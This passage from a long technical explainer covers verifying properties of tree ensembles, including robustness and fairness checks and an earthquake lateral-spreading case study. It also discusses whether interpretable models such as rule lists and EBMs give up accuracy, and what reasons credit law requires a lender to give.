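A rule list that never mentions race can't depend on it. Other properties take more care to prove because the order of the rules matters. Suppose the bank wants to prove that its loan rule list never approves anyone with a past default and short employment. Each of the three approving rules requires a clean record or long employment, so such an applicant matches none of them and the final rule refuses the loan. On a long list, this kind of check can be hard even for a program.

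In an additive model without pairwise terms, a feature's curve shows whether the score is monotone in that feature. A program can find the highest score that anyone in a given group of applicants could get. It takes the highest point of each curve within the range allowed for that group, then adds these values and the constant. If the total is below the threshold, the model refuses everyone in the group. The result is exact if D allows every combination of the features' values.

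Functions of two features make the highest possible score harder to find. The highest value in an income-and-record table may occur at a different income from the peak of the income curve, so the sum of the separate maxima may be higher than any score an applicant can reach.

### Searching a forest for a counterexample

Because a forest's score is constant inside each of its boxes, a program can prove a property of infinitely many inputs by checking a finite number of boxes. The loan forest has eight boxes, one for each combination of its three features. Applicants with a past default and short employment all fall into two of these boxes, which have scores of 1/3 and 0. Both scores are below the 2/3 needed for approval, which proves that the forest approves nobody in this group.

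A larger forest has too many boxes to list, so analysts use a solver to search for a counterexample. They give it the forest, the domain and the opposite of the property they hope to prove. For the loan forest, the solver looks for three values, each 0 or 1, that satisfy

record = 0, employment = 0, and income + record + employment ≥ 2.

Substituting the two zeros leaves income ≥ 2, which is impossible. The solver reports that no solution exists, which proves the property. If the bank had tried to prove that nobody with a past default gets a loan, the solver would have found applicant B, who has a high income and long employment, as a counterexample.

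The same approach works for boosted trees. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) point out in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that the main difference after training is that a random forest divides the sum of its trees' outputs by the number of trees.

### Mixed-integer programs

To prove that a decision is robust, an analyst can look for the smallest change that reverses it. If that change is larger than the permitted error, the decision is safe. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, find it with a mixed-integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their translation works as follows:

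1. Give each test in the forest a variable that is 1 if the test holds and 0 if it doesn't. Anyone with an income below $20,000 also has an income below $35,000, so the variable for the lower threshold can't exceed the variable for the higher one.
2. Give each leaf a variable, and require the leaf variables in each tree to add up to 1.
3. Add inequalities that allow a leaf's variable to be 1 only if the tests on its path have the right results.
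4. Multiply each leaf's value by its variable, add up the products, and require the total to be on the other side of the decision threshold.
5. Among all solutions, find the one closest to the original input.

Kantchelian and colleagues tried this on models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. Their 1,000 boosted trees misclassified 0.25% of test images and their forest of 80 trees 0.20%, compared with 1.5% for logistic regression. Yet the two ensembles were the easiest of the seven models to fool, by every measure the researchers used for the size of a change. Among the linear models, the one regularised to be sparse was much easier to fool than the one regularised to spread its weight over many pixels, so the sparsity that makes a model easier to read can also make it more fragile.

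The researchers then trained a new boosted model on more than 11 million altered images. An attacker had to change many more pixels to fool it than to fool the original, but the new model was more sensitive to changes measured in other ways. It was also much harder to analyse. After a day on a six-core machine, the solver was still searching for the smallest change to an image that would fool it.

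No known method avoids such cases entirely. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding an input with a positive score is NP-complete. Their proof builds one small tree for each condition in a logical formula, as do the hardness proofs for explaining a forest's decision.

### Overlapping leaves and upper bounds

For a single tree, a program can find the smallest change by checking the leaves one at a time. For an ensemble, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) draws a graph with one point for each leaf and connects two leaves if their boxes overlap. A set of leaves, one from each tree, can be active together exactly when every pair is connected, which makes the set a clique.

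This works because if every pair of boxes in a collection overlaps, all the boxes have a point in common. Circles lack this property, since three of them can overlap in pairs without all three sharing a point.

The graph also shows that verification is more manageable with few trees or few features. For K trees with n leaves each and d features, the time needed grows at most in proportion to nᴷ or (2Kn)ᵈ, whichever is smaller. With 100 trees of 32 leaves, nᴷ is about 10¹⁵⁰. If the data have only four features, (2Kn)ᵈ is about 1.7 × 10¹⁵, which is still large.

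For bigger problems, Chen and colleagues compute only an upper bound on the score. The simplest bound is the sum of the highest leaf value each tree could reach. In the loan example, the record and employment trees cannot contribute any votes and the income tree can contribute at most one, so the bound is one vote, which completes the proof.

The simple bound can also be too high. Suppose one tree adds 1 for incomes below $30,000 and another adds 1 for incomes of $50,000 or more. The bound is 2, but nobody can score more than 1. Merging the two trees into one list of compatible leaves lowers the bound to 1. The algorithm merges small groups of trees, then merges the results, and can stop at any stage. Stopping early never produces a false certificate, but it may leave a true property unproved.

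On a particle-physics dataset, the mixed-integer method took an average of 68 minutes per case, while the merging method took 1.29 seconds. The safe distance the merging method could guarantee averaged 79% of the true one on that dataset and 66% on a web-spam dataset.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, a program that searches more selectively. It picks one leaf from each tree in turn, keeping only leaves that can be active together. At each step, it adds the values of the leaves chosen so far to the value of the best compatible leaf in every remaining tree, and continues from the most promising combination. That total is an upper bound on the score. Veritas also constructs actual inputs, whose scores are lower bounds on the maximum score. If the upper bound is below the threshold, no input can reach the threshold. If a lower bound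 is above the threshold, the input that produced it is a counterexample. If the threshold lies between the bounds, the search hasn't settled the question.

Veritas can also compare two inputs. To look for unfair treatment, it can search for two people who differ only in a protected feature but whose scores are as far apart as possible. The same kind of search can reveal odd behaviour that nobody thought to test for. In a model that predicts a YouTube video's views, adding the words "big" and "trailers" to "live", "breaking", "news" and "war" raised the prediction about a hundredfold.

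Devos and colleagues tested Veritas on 2,160 random questions for each of four datasets, using ensembles of 25 to 500 trees with depths from three to eight. Veritas had 30 seconds per question. The gap between its lower and upper bounds was at most half of the upper bound in more than 95% of cases on three of the datasets, and in 69% of cases on the particle-physics data. A gap of half the upper bound may be too wide to settle a particular question.

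### Training forests that are easier to verify

Exact verification remains limited. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that their method, which lists all the boxes, was practical for up to 25 trees on data with few features. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, timed a mixed-integer solver on forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths from three to nine. Verification time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both depth and number of trees. It did not correlate with training time, and the methods that quickly trained accurate, robust models typically produced models that were slow to verify.

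An owner who knows in advance that the forest will need a certificate can train it differently. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) starts from the reason results for separate trees don't combine. Suppose three trees agree on a case where a feature has the value 11. One tree changes its vote if the value falls to 10, another changes its vote if the value rises above 12, and the third isn't affected. A change of up to 2 can flip either of the first two votes but not both, so the majority decision is safe even though each of those two trees is fragile.

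One method prunes a forest until different trees never use nearby thresholds on the same feature. A small change to one feature can then affect only one tree. In polynomial time, a program can find the smallest change that flips each tree's prediction and combine the results. The pruned forests took seconds to verify and were more robust than ordinary ones, but somewhat less accurate on unaltered data.

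### Measuring how often a property fails

A single counterexample doesn't show whether a failure is rare. BoxQTE, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, measures the share of the input space where a property fails. A solver finds two boxes of inputs that receive different decisions, where a change that shouldn't affect the decision, such as a change of gender, could move an input from one box to the other. The program calculates how much of the first box is affected, excludes that pair, and repeats the search. It can stop at any time with guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the share.

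Zhao and colleagues tested BoxQTE on models with 50 boosted trees of depth three, in 25 combinations of dataset, property and permitted change. It found the exact share of affected inputs in every case within ten minutes, averaging 131 seconds. In a model of whether a bank's customers would open a term deposit, changing age alone could reverse the decision for 8.2% of inputs. In a credit model, changing gender could do so for 2.2% of inputs and changing age for 0.04%. In an hour, programs that could test the credit model only by querying it found at most 1,930 of the inputs affected by age. BoxQTE mapped all of them in 27 seconds and then produced about a million examples.

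These percentages treat all possible inputs as equally common. The share of the bank's real customers who are affected could be anywhere from zero to far more than 8.2%, depending on how many fall in the affected boxes. The number of box pairs grows steeply with the size of the ensemble, so the method may not work for a forest with hundreds of deep trees.

Calzavara and colleagues' fairness method finds conditions, such as "monthly salary above $4,000", under which the protected features are guaranteed to have no effect. It looks for short conditions first and adds longer ones if there is time. If the analyst stops it early, the list of conditions is incomplete, but every condition on it is correct.

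### Four rules for an earthquake model

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, applied verification to models of lateral spreading, which happens when an earthquake liquefies wet soil and the ground slides towards a free face, such as a riverbank. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, and lateral spreading occurred at 42% of them. Each site has four features: groundwater depth w, distance ℓ to the nearest free face, slope s and peak ground acceleration p, which measures the strength of the shaking.

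Earlier work had found that an XGBoost model trained on these data sometimes predicted lower risk for stronger shaking. Kumar wrote four rules that a sensible model should obey. The model's score, F, is in log-odds, and the model predicts spreading if F is above zero.

- Deep groundwater: if w > 5 metres, then F ≤ 0.
- Stronger shaking: if two sites differ only in p, the site with the higher p has at least as high an F.
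- Distance: if ℓ > 2.5 kilometres and p < 0.35 g, then F ≤ 0.
- Flat ground: if s < 0.1%, ℓ > 2.5 kilometres and p < 0.35 g, then F ≤ 0.

The flat-ground rule follows from the distance rule. Kumar included it to see whether a model that breaks the distance rule also breaks it where spreading is least plausible.

The models were boosted trees from XGBoost and explainable boosting machines (EBMs). Some were trained with monotonic constraints, which prevent the score from moving in the wrong direction as a feature rises. The constrained XGBoost model had constraints on groundwater depth, distance and shaking. One EBM was constrained on shaking only, and another on all four features.

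| Model | Deep groundwater | Stronger shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | broken | broken | broken | broken | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, three constraints | broken | proved | broken | broken | 69.3% |
| EBM, unconstrained | broken | broken | broken | broken | 80.1% |
| EBM, shaking constraint | broken | proved | broken | broken | 70.5% |
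| EBM, four constraints | broken | proved | proved | proved | 67.2% |

Both unconstrained models broke all four rules. The constraints made the models obey the shaking rule but lowered accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points. Of 33 versions of the models, none was more than 80% accurate and also obeyed the shaking rule on all 120 sampled combinations of the other features.

The lost accuracy was measured on sites that the models hadn't seen in training, so the patterns that break the rules do help predict what happened in Christchurch. Shaking strength may partly stand in for location or soil type, which are not among the four features, and such a pattern could fail in another city.

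### Why the constraints were not enough

A monotonic constraint controls the direction of an effect but not its size. Even if deeper groundwater always lowers the score, it may not lower it enough to outweigh a nearby riverbank. For example, the EBM with four constraints predicted spreading with a probability of 50.3% at a site where the groundwater was 5.003 metres deep and a free face was three metres away.

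Kumar describes this as a violation by a thin margin, but the solver returns any counterexample, not necessarily the worst one. Two searches of the unconstrained XGBoost model for violations of the same rule returned sites with probabilities of 52% and 80%. To find the size of the worst violation, an analyst would need a program that maximises the score, such as Veritas.

If a model is provably monotone in all four features, checking the groundwater rule takes a single prediction. Of the sites the rule covers, the one most prone to spreading has groundwater just over 5 metres deep, zero distance to a free face, the steepest slope and the strongest shaking. If the model predicts no spreading there, it predicts none at any site with deeper groundwater.

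### Solver times and the proof tree by tree

The unconstrained XGBoost model had 100 trees and 2,380 leaves, and the solver found a counterexample to each rule within a second. For the distance rule, it took 0.19 seconds. Kumar also tried a grid of 200 values per feature, or 1.6 billion combinations. The grid search took 184 seconds and found no violation, because the violations were in a strip five metres wide, between two points on the grid. A strip that narrow may matter little in practice, but an engineer relying on the grid search would have been wrongly confident that the model obeyed the rule.

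Proving the shaking rule is slower because the solver has to compare two inputs. For the constrained XGBoost model, the direct proof took 480 seconds. Kumar obtained the same result in 0.6 seconds by checking each tree separately. Checking them separately is enough because the model adds up the trees' outputs, so if none of them falls when shaking (p) increases and the other inputs stay fixed, the total can't fall either.

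This shortcut can prove that the ensemble passes the check, but not that it fails. If one tree's output falls by 0.1 at a certain level of shaking and another's rises by 0.3 at the same level, the ensemble's output still rises.

The same caution applies to an EBM with pair functions. The unconstrained EBM's shaking curve fell in 272 segments, but the pair functions might have offset those falls. Kumar's sampled sites suggest they didn't, since the unconstrained EBMs broke the shaking rule on 116 of 120 combinations.

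Checking the distance rule on the unconstrained EBM took 1,331 seconds, about 7,000 times as long as on XGBoost, and required a more specialised solver. The solver's version of the EBM had about 26,000 nodes, nearly 90% of them from the six pair functions. If the EBM had no pair functions, adding up the highest allowed point on each curve would have completed the check almost immediately.

### The SHAP chart at a counterexample

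Kumar also computed Shapley values with SHAP for a site where the unconstrained XGBoost model broke the groundwater rule. The groundwater was 5.65 metres deep, but the model gave a 91% probability of spreading. The Shapley values were +1.67 for distance, +0.61 for shaking, +0.52 for slope and −0.12 for groundwater.

Groundwater, the feature that makes the prediction a violation, ranked last in the chart. An engineer reading from the top would see three plausible reasons for the prediction and might stop there. The Shapley values may be correct. The prediction is wrong because groundwater contributed so little to it, when a depth of 5.65 metres should have outweighed everything else. But Shapley values only divide up the score, so only someone who already knew the rule could tell from the chart that the score was unacceptable.

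### Readable models and verified models

Being able to read a model is different from being able to prove that it follows a rule, as the earthquake models show. Anyone can plot the EBM's curves, yet the model broke all four rules. The constrained XGBoost model is far too large to read, but there is a proof that stronger shaking never lowers its predicted risk.

A reader can spot some violations without a solver. The dip in the EBM's shaking curve is visible on the plot, and the researchers who previously used an EBM on these data found it that way. The distance rule is harder to check by eye because it depends on the combined height of several curves and tables.

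Verification checks only the properties that someone specifies. A hospital would probably not have written a rule about asthma before its doctors saw the asthma term in the pneumonia model. Reading a model is therefore a good way to find rules worth checking, and a solver can then check them on inputs that no reader would think of. A proof that a property holds gives little insight into how the model works, whereas a counterexample at least provides a case to examine.

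### What a certificate leaves open

The rules themselves may be wrong or incomplete. Kumar's limits of 5 metres and 2.5 kilometres are engineering judgements for Christchurch, and other sites would need different ones. The sleep apnea score fails a test requiring that sex have no effect, but doctors may have good reason to use sex as a risk factor. A loan model can pass the same test for race and still treat racial groups differently through postcode or another feature correlated with race. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, who work on safety-critical systems, caution that robustness and a plausible range of outputs generally don't make a system safe on their own.

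The guarantee covers only inputs inside the domain. Kumar's domain contains 7,289 of the 7,291 sites but excludes an earthquake with a peak acceleration of 0.7 g. A domain can also be too broad. Only four training sites were more than 2.5 kilometres from a free face and had shaking below 0.35 g, so a counterexample there may describe a site that hardly ever occurs. Excluding unusual inputs would make the rules easier to prove, but it would remove the guarantee where the model has the least data.

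The proof also applies to the solver's version of the model, which must match the software in use. XGBoost, for example, rounds its numbers to 32 bits and stores a constant separately from the trees. Leaving out that constant would shift every score. Kumar ran each XGBoost counterexample through the actual model to confirm it. A proof that no counterexample exists can't be confirmed this way because it produces no input to run.

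A model can obey every rule and still be useless. Calzavara and colleagues point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is robust to any change in its input. A model that never predicts spreading would satisfy all four of Kumar's rules and classify 58% of the Christchurch sites correctly. The EBM with four constraints classified 67.2% of its test sites correctly, and none of its three proofs identifies the sites it got wrong.

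## How much accuracy a transparent model gives up

Many organisations use forests they can't read because they expect any readable model to make more mistakes. Breiman shared this expectation, writing in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, published the same year as his paper on forests, that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". He called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better. He graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction.

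Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Her claim covers structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and past arrests, rather than raw pixels or sound. She says that on structured data, forests, boosted trees and neural networks often predict no better than logistic regression or a rule list if the analyst has prepared the features properly. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, go further and say that people can nearly always find an accurate model that is also interpretable.

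Rudin came to this view while predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes from electrical records, some more than a century old. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Using readable models helped more than changing the algorithm, because power engineers could comment on them and point out faults in the data. Fixing those faults improved the predictions significantly.

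Data preparation affects the comparison. If an analyst adds a column for debt divided by income, a linear model can use that ratio directly, while a forest without the column would have to approximate it with many splits. The new column moves some of the complexity from the model into the features. For a fair comparison, the forest needs that column too.

Credit scoring provided an early counterexample to Breiman. In a reply to Breiman's essay, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, wrote that all his models with 27 to 36 features did equally well on test data. His additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that this was an exception. In 2018 the same company, now called FICO, ran a competition to build a black-box model of credit risk and explain it afterwards. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead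 and won a prize. She reports that interpretable and black-box models were equally accurate on the data.

### A good tree that the algorithm misses

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman judged readable models by two weak examples, linear models and trees grown by CART. A linear model can't show a risk of rearrest that falls with age and then levels off, although an additive model can. CART, which Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984, is a greedy algorithm, so it can miss an accurate small tree even when one exists.

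For example, suppose a loan goes bad exactly when one of two yes/no features is "yes" and the other is "no", and all four combinations are equally common. A tree with four leaves predicts every outcome correctly. But splitting on either feature alone leaves half the loans on each side bad, so neither split improves the predictions by itself. A greedy algorithm may therefore stop, or split on a third feature that is only slightly informative. An algorithm that compares whole trees would find the four-leaf tree.

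This distinction leaves two separate questions about any dataset: whether an accurate readable model exists, and whether anyone can find it in reasonable time.

### How CORELS searches all the rule lists

For rule lists, a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) can answer the second question with a proof. It looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

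With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous. From 300 candidate conditions, one can build more than two trillion ordered lists of five. CORELS builds lists from the top down and uses bounds to discard most of them unseen. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes several kinds of bound, which we can illustrate with 1,000 training cases and λ = 0.01:

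- **Errors already made.** Suppose the best list so far has three rules and 330 errors, for a total of 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. Another list begins with two rules that misclassify 345 of the people they cover. Later rules never see those people, so every list with this beginning scores at least 0.345 + 0.02 = 0.365. CORELS discards them all.
- **Rules that cover too few people.** A rule that covers fewer than ten people can prevent fewer than ten errors, which is less than it costs. No optimal list contains one.
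- **Beginnings that cover the same people.** If two beginnings of equal length cover the same people, whatever follows will face the same remaining cases. CORELS keeps only the beginning with fewer errors.

The search has proved its best list optimal once no unexplored list can beat it. On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS usually finds the best list within seconds and takes up to about ten minutes to prove it optimal.

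### The rule list for rearrest

On the COMPAS data from Broward County, CORELS produced this list for predicting arrest within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three past offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

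Rudin says the list is as accurate as COMPAS, with similar rates of true and false positives and negatives, though she gives no percentages. The list also needs only three inputs, far fewer than COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so a list that matches it could still be less accurate than a modern ensemble. More relevantly, Angelino and colleagues found that their optimal lists were as accurate as random forests on these data and on police records of stops and searches in New York.

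That comparison with forests comes from experiments, not from the optimality proof, which shows only that no other list built from the same candidate conditions has a lower value of the training objective. If the candidates included "aged 21 to 23" but not "aged 21 to 24", the search did not cover lists that use the second. A decision tree or an additive model might also be more accurate than any rule list. The objective gives equal weight to wrongly predicting an arrest and missing one, though a court may consider one of these errors worse.

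The proof doesn't guarantee accuracy on new cases either. A standard result, which Rudin and Carlson call the Occam's razor bound, gives some protection. If an algorithm chooses from |F| possible models using n independent training cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(log|F| + log(1/δ))/2n].

If each rule and the final "otherwise" can predict either outcome, the two trillion lists of five conditions become 64 times as many. With 7,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.05, so under the guarantee the list's true error could still be about five percentage points higher than its training error. The bound is pessimistic by design, and test cases give a better estimate.

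### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

CORELS has to run before anyone knows whether a short rule list is accurate. Rudin and her colleagues also have a theory about when to expect an accurate one. It starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a model class F as

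{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ},

where L is the average loss on the training data and θ is a margin chosen by the analyst. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to this set. Their main argument compares a complex class, such as forests, with a simpler class inside it, such as small trees:

1. Assume that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ.
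2. Assume that the loss is smooth, so a small change in a model's outputs changes its loss only a little.
3. If the Rashomon set is large, it has room for many separate balls of radius δ, each centred on a good complex model.
4. By the first assumption, each ball contains a simple model, which is also in the Rashomon set and therefore nearly as accurate as the best complex one.

The argument relies mostly on the first assumption, that every good forest has a small tree close to it. The best forest must then have one too, and smoothness limits how much worse that tree can be. If the Rashomon set is large, there are many such trees.

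Whether the assumption holds depends on the classes. Semenova and colleagues list a result guaranteeing that a fixed grid of N cells can approximate a smooth function of d features with an error at most proportional to N^(−1/d). Halving that bound takes 2ᵈ times as many cells, or 1,024 times as many for ten features. A tree that chooses its own splits may need far fewer, especially if only two or three features matter, but it may still be too large to read. The smoothness assumption also fails if L counts wrong decisions, because a tiny change in a score can move it across the threshold.

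Semenova and colleagues also give a version of the argument that does not assume smoothness. If 1% of 100,000 models are good and the simple models are a random sample of 526 of them, the sample has about a 99.5% chance of containing a good one. They acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample. This matters because even the "large" Rashomon ratios they measured for trees of depth seven were only about 10⁻³⁹, so a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ trees to be likely to include a good one.

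The experiments support the theory better than you would expect from these numbers. Semenova and colleagues trained logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on 38 public classification datasets. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees for each division of the data, with a margin θ of five percentage points. Wherever the ratio was large, all five algorithms performed within about five points of each other and did about as well on new cases as in training. The algorithms sometimes performed similarly when the ratio was small too, so similar performance does not imply a large ratio.

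As a rule of thumb, Rudin and colleagues suggest from this work that an analyst first run several standard algorithms. If they perform similarly, searching for an interpretable model is probably worthwhile, though it may take a lot of computation. Five percentage points is a generous definition of "similarly", since a bank with 100,000 applicants would make 5,000 more mistakes with a model that much less accurate.

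### Why noise helps simple models

Rudin thinks the theory applies mainly to noisy problems, where people with identical records can have different outcomes. Two borrowers may match on every recorded fact, yet one repays and the other loses a job and defaults. Recognising a chair in a photograph is not noisy in this sense, because the same image always shows a chair. She accepts that complex neural networks are far better at such problems.

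*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains how noise could favour simple models. Noise makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample, so complex models overfit and do worse on new cases. The analyst responds by restricting the class to simpler models, and a larger share of the models in that class then perform nearly as well as the best one. The paper proves part of this argument for ridge regression, where adding random noise to the features acts like a penalty on large weights and increases this share, called the Rashomon ratio. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the analyst has to simplify even if a complex process produced the data.

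In a test of 1,000 cases, if a model is right 70% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If it is right 99% of the time, the standard error is about 0.3 points. A true advantage of one point could easily go unnoticed on the noisy problem, where accuracy is 70%.

Simple models often look as accurate as complex ones because the data are noisy. Noise may leave the complex model with no real advantage, or it may make a small advantage hard to detect. With enough data, a complex model can be more accurate even on a noisy problem, because it can learn finer patterns without overfitting.

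### Comparisons on real data

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran the widest recent comparison of transparent models. They tested nine methods for predicting numbers on 137 datasets and seven methods for predicting yes/no outcomes on 79 more. The methods included linear models, trees, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula.

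For numerical outcomes, EBMs ranked first. Symbolic regression, a neural additive model and a polynomial regression came next, followed by trees and linear models. Anyone who chooses ordinary linear regression for its interpretability may therefore be giving up accuracy that another transparent model would keep. For yes/no outcomes, EBMs had only a slight lead, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

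The study also tested Rudin's argument about trees. A program that searches for optimal sparse trees produced much smaller trees than the greedy algorithm, which made them easier to read but no more accurate. The greedy trees scored slightly higher and trained about a hundred times faster. The comparison is not quite even, because the optimal program minimises errors plus a penalty for size, while Billa and colleagues scored the models on F1, which gives special weight to the rarer outcome if that is the one being predicted.

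Billa and colleagues tested no forests or boosted trees, so their results don't show how much accuracy the best transparent model gives up. Direct comparisons have had mixed results. In the heart-attack screening study, the EBM did about as well as boosted trees and the tabular foundation model TabICL. But on the Christchurch earthquake data, unconstrained XGBoost was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than an unconstrained EBM.

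In credit scoring, how much accuracy a transparent model gives up depends on which one is chosen. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, cite several studies in which boosted trees and forests predicted defaults better than logistic regression. One of them, by Alonso and Carbó, estimated that machine learning could reduce the capital that banks must hold by 12.4% to 17%. Using data on loans made through Lending Club, Schwartz and colleagues trained XGBoost on all 87 features, ranked the features by Shapley value, and fitted transparent models, including an EBM, to the top ten. These performed comparably to the full XGBoost model, which was still useful for choosing the features and as a benchmark.

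Rudin has proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black box for important decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She also suggests a stricter rule that would ban a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

### What ten rules can recover

A small tree clearly falls short on the income survey that Liu and colleagues used. The data contain 4,000 Americans' answers to about 15,000 questions. The table compares Liu and colleagues' four-leaf tree, their ensemble of 500 boosted trees and ten rules that they extracted from the ensemble. The last column gives the typical error as a share of the standard deviation of income, which is the error from always guessing the average.

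| Model | Rules to read | Variance explained on new cases | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 4 | 28% | 85% |
| Extracted rules | 10 | 50% | 71% |
| Boosted ensemble | 32,000 | 55% | 67% |

The ten rules recover about four fifths of the difference between the tree and the ensemble. So although the ensemble explains nearly twice as much variance as the single tree, most of its advantage doesn't depend on its 32,000 rules. The example is weaker evidence about trees in general, since a tree with ten or twenty leaves might also have done better than this one with four.

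The extraction method treats every node of every tree as a possible rule, defined by the tests on the path from the root to that node. It chooses a small set of rules and weights them so that their weighted sum fits the true outcomes as closely as possible. The analyst limits either the number of rules or the total number of tests in them. Within one tree, the method can't select both a node and one of its descendants. Unlike earlier methods, it can end a rule before the path reaches a leaf, so most rules can stay simple while a few keep more tests.

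Liu and colleagues recommend trying a range of budgets. On a wind dataset, accuracy rose steeply up to 16 rules and hardly at all after that. They also prove that, with enough data, the extracted model predicts about as well as the best combination of the ensemble's rules under the same budget. This guarantee is relative to other compact models, so it doesn't limit how much accuracy is lost compared with the full ensemble.

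The extracted rules are a new model with its own weights, so a bank benefits from their readability only if it uses them to make its decisions.

### When to expect a gap

Billa and colleagues looked for properties of a dataset that predict which transparent model will do best. For numerical outcomes, they found several:

- If one feature is strongly correlated with the outcome, all the methods perform similarly.
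- If a linear model fits the data badly, additive models, trees and symbolic regression gain an advantage over linear ones.
- With many features and few cases, EBMs and trees lose accuracy, while linear models and symbolic regression hold up better.
- With many cases, symbolic regression falls behind, apparently because it keeps its formulas too short.

A random forest trained on these properties could predict the difference in accuracy between most pairs of methods when the outcome was a number, but it rarely did better than guessing the average difference when the outcome was yes/no. An analyst with a yes/no problem therefore has to try several models.

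No comparable study here predicts the gap between transparent models and ensembles, but the form of the models suggests when it may be large. An EBM with pairs can't represent an effect that depends on three features at once, such as a drug that is dangerous only for older patients with kidney disease who also take a second drug. If such effects are strong and the data contain enough cases to learn them, a deep ensemble should be more accurate. The gap may also be large when the features are raw measurements. In the sonar data, where Breiman's forest did much better than its single trees, each feature is the strength of an echo in one frequency band and means little alone.

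### Equally accurate models with different reasons

A large Rashomon set, meaning many different models with about the same accuracy, makes it easier to find a readable model but harder to say what the data show. Suppose one bank's model uses income and another's uses home ownership, which is closely correlated with income. The two models may be equally accurate, and each bank can correctly explain its own. Yet one bank would tell a refused applicant that the reason was income, and the other would say it was home ownership. The banks may also reach different decisions about the same applicant.

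Rudin sees an advantage in having many equally accurate models, because an expert can choose one that relies on facts people can check, or one that never lowers its risk estimate when the estimate should rise. She notes that some researchers disagree. The reasons an applicant receives also depend partly on which model the expert chooses.

A single model's importance scores are therefore a poor answer to questions about the data. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed giving a range instead, which they call model class reliance. It runs from the lowest to the highest importance that a feature has in any model in the Rashomon set. Every good model in the class relies on the feature if the lowest value is well above zero, and none relies on it much if the highest is close to zero.

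Least-squares regression shows how such a range behaves, because Semenova and colleagues give an exact formula for its Rashomon set. The set is an ellipsoid around the best weights. Suppose two features have a variance of 1, a correlation of c and best weights of 1 each. If we accept any model whose mean squared error is within θ of the lowest, each weight can lie anywhere in the range

1 ± √(θ/(1 − c²)).

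With θ = 0.05 and uncorrelated features, each weight lies between 0.78 and 1.22. With a correlation of 0.9, the range widens to between 0.49 and 1.51, and when one weight rises, the other has to fall. One acceptable model gives the first feature almost three times the weight of the second, and another does the reverse. If we raise θ to 0.2, the range includes zero, so some acceptable model ignores the first feature.

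The range therefore depends on the class of models and on the margin, which the analyst chooses. A feature that every good linear model needs may be unnecessary in a good tree. Calculating the range also requires searching through all the good models. Researchers can now list every good sparse tree for some datasets and describe the good additive models. But the class of forests and boosted trees is so large that Semenova and colleagues had to estimate its Rashomon set by sampling much simpler trees.

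Even an exact range describes only one sample of data. The Rashomon importance distribution, a method from Rudin's laboratory, draws many bootstrap samples, finds the good models for each, and records how important each feature is across all of them. This gives each feature a distribution of importance values instead of a single value.

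## What reasons a person refused by a model can be given

A bank that refuses an applicant only has to explain the decision of the model it used, even if an equally accurate model would give different reasons. The reason it gives must be true of that decision, so the bank can't cite income if its model ignores income. The reason must also be specific, because "your score was too low" is true of every refusal. The applicant must be able to challenge it, for example by showing that the default on file belongs to someone else. A full printout of a forest would be true and specific, but few applicants could use it to challenge the refusal.

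By November 2024, 54% of European banks were using AI in credit scoring, according to European Banking Authority figures that Schwartz and colleagues cite. Banks still mostly used logistic regression and related models to estimate the risk of default.

### US credit law

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application has to give its reasons or tell the applicant about the right to receive them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state its principal reasons specifically. The lender can't just cite its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score.

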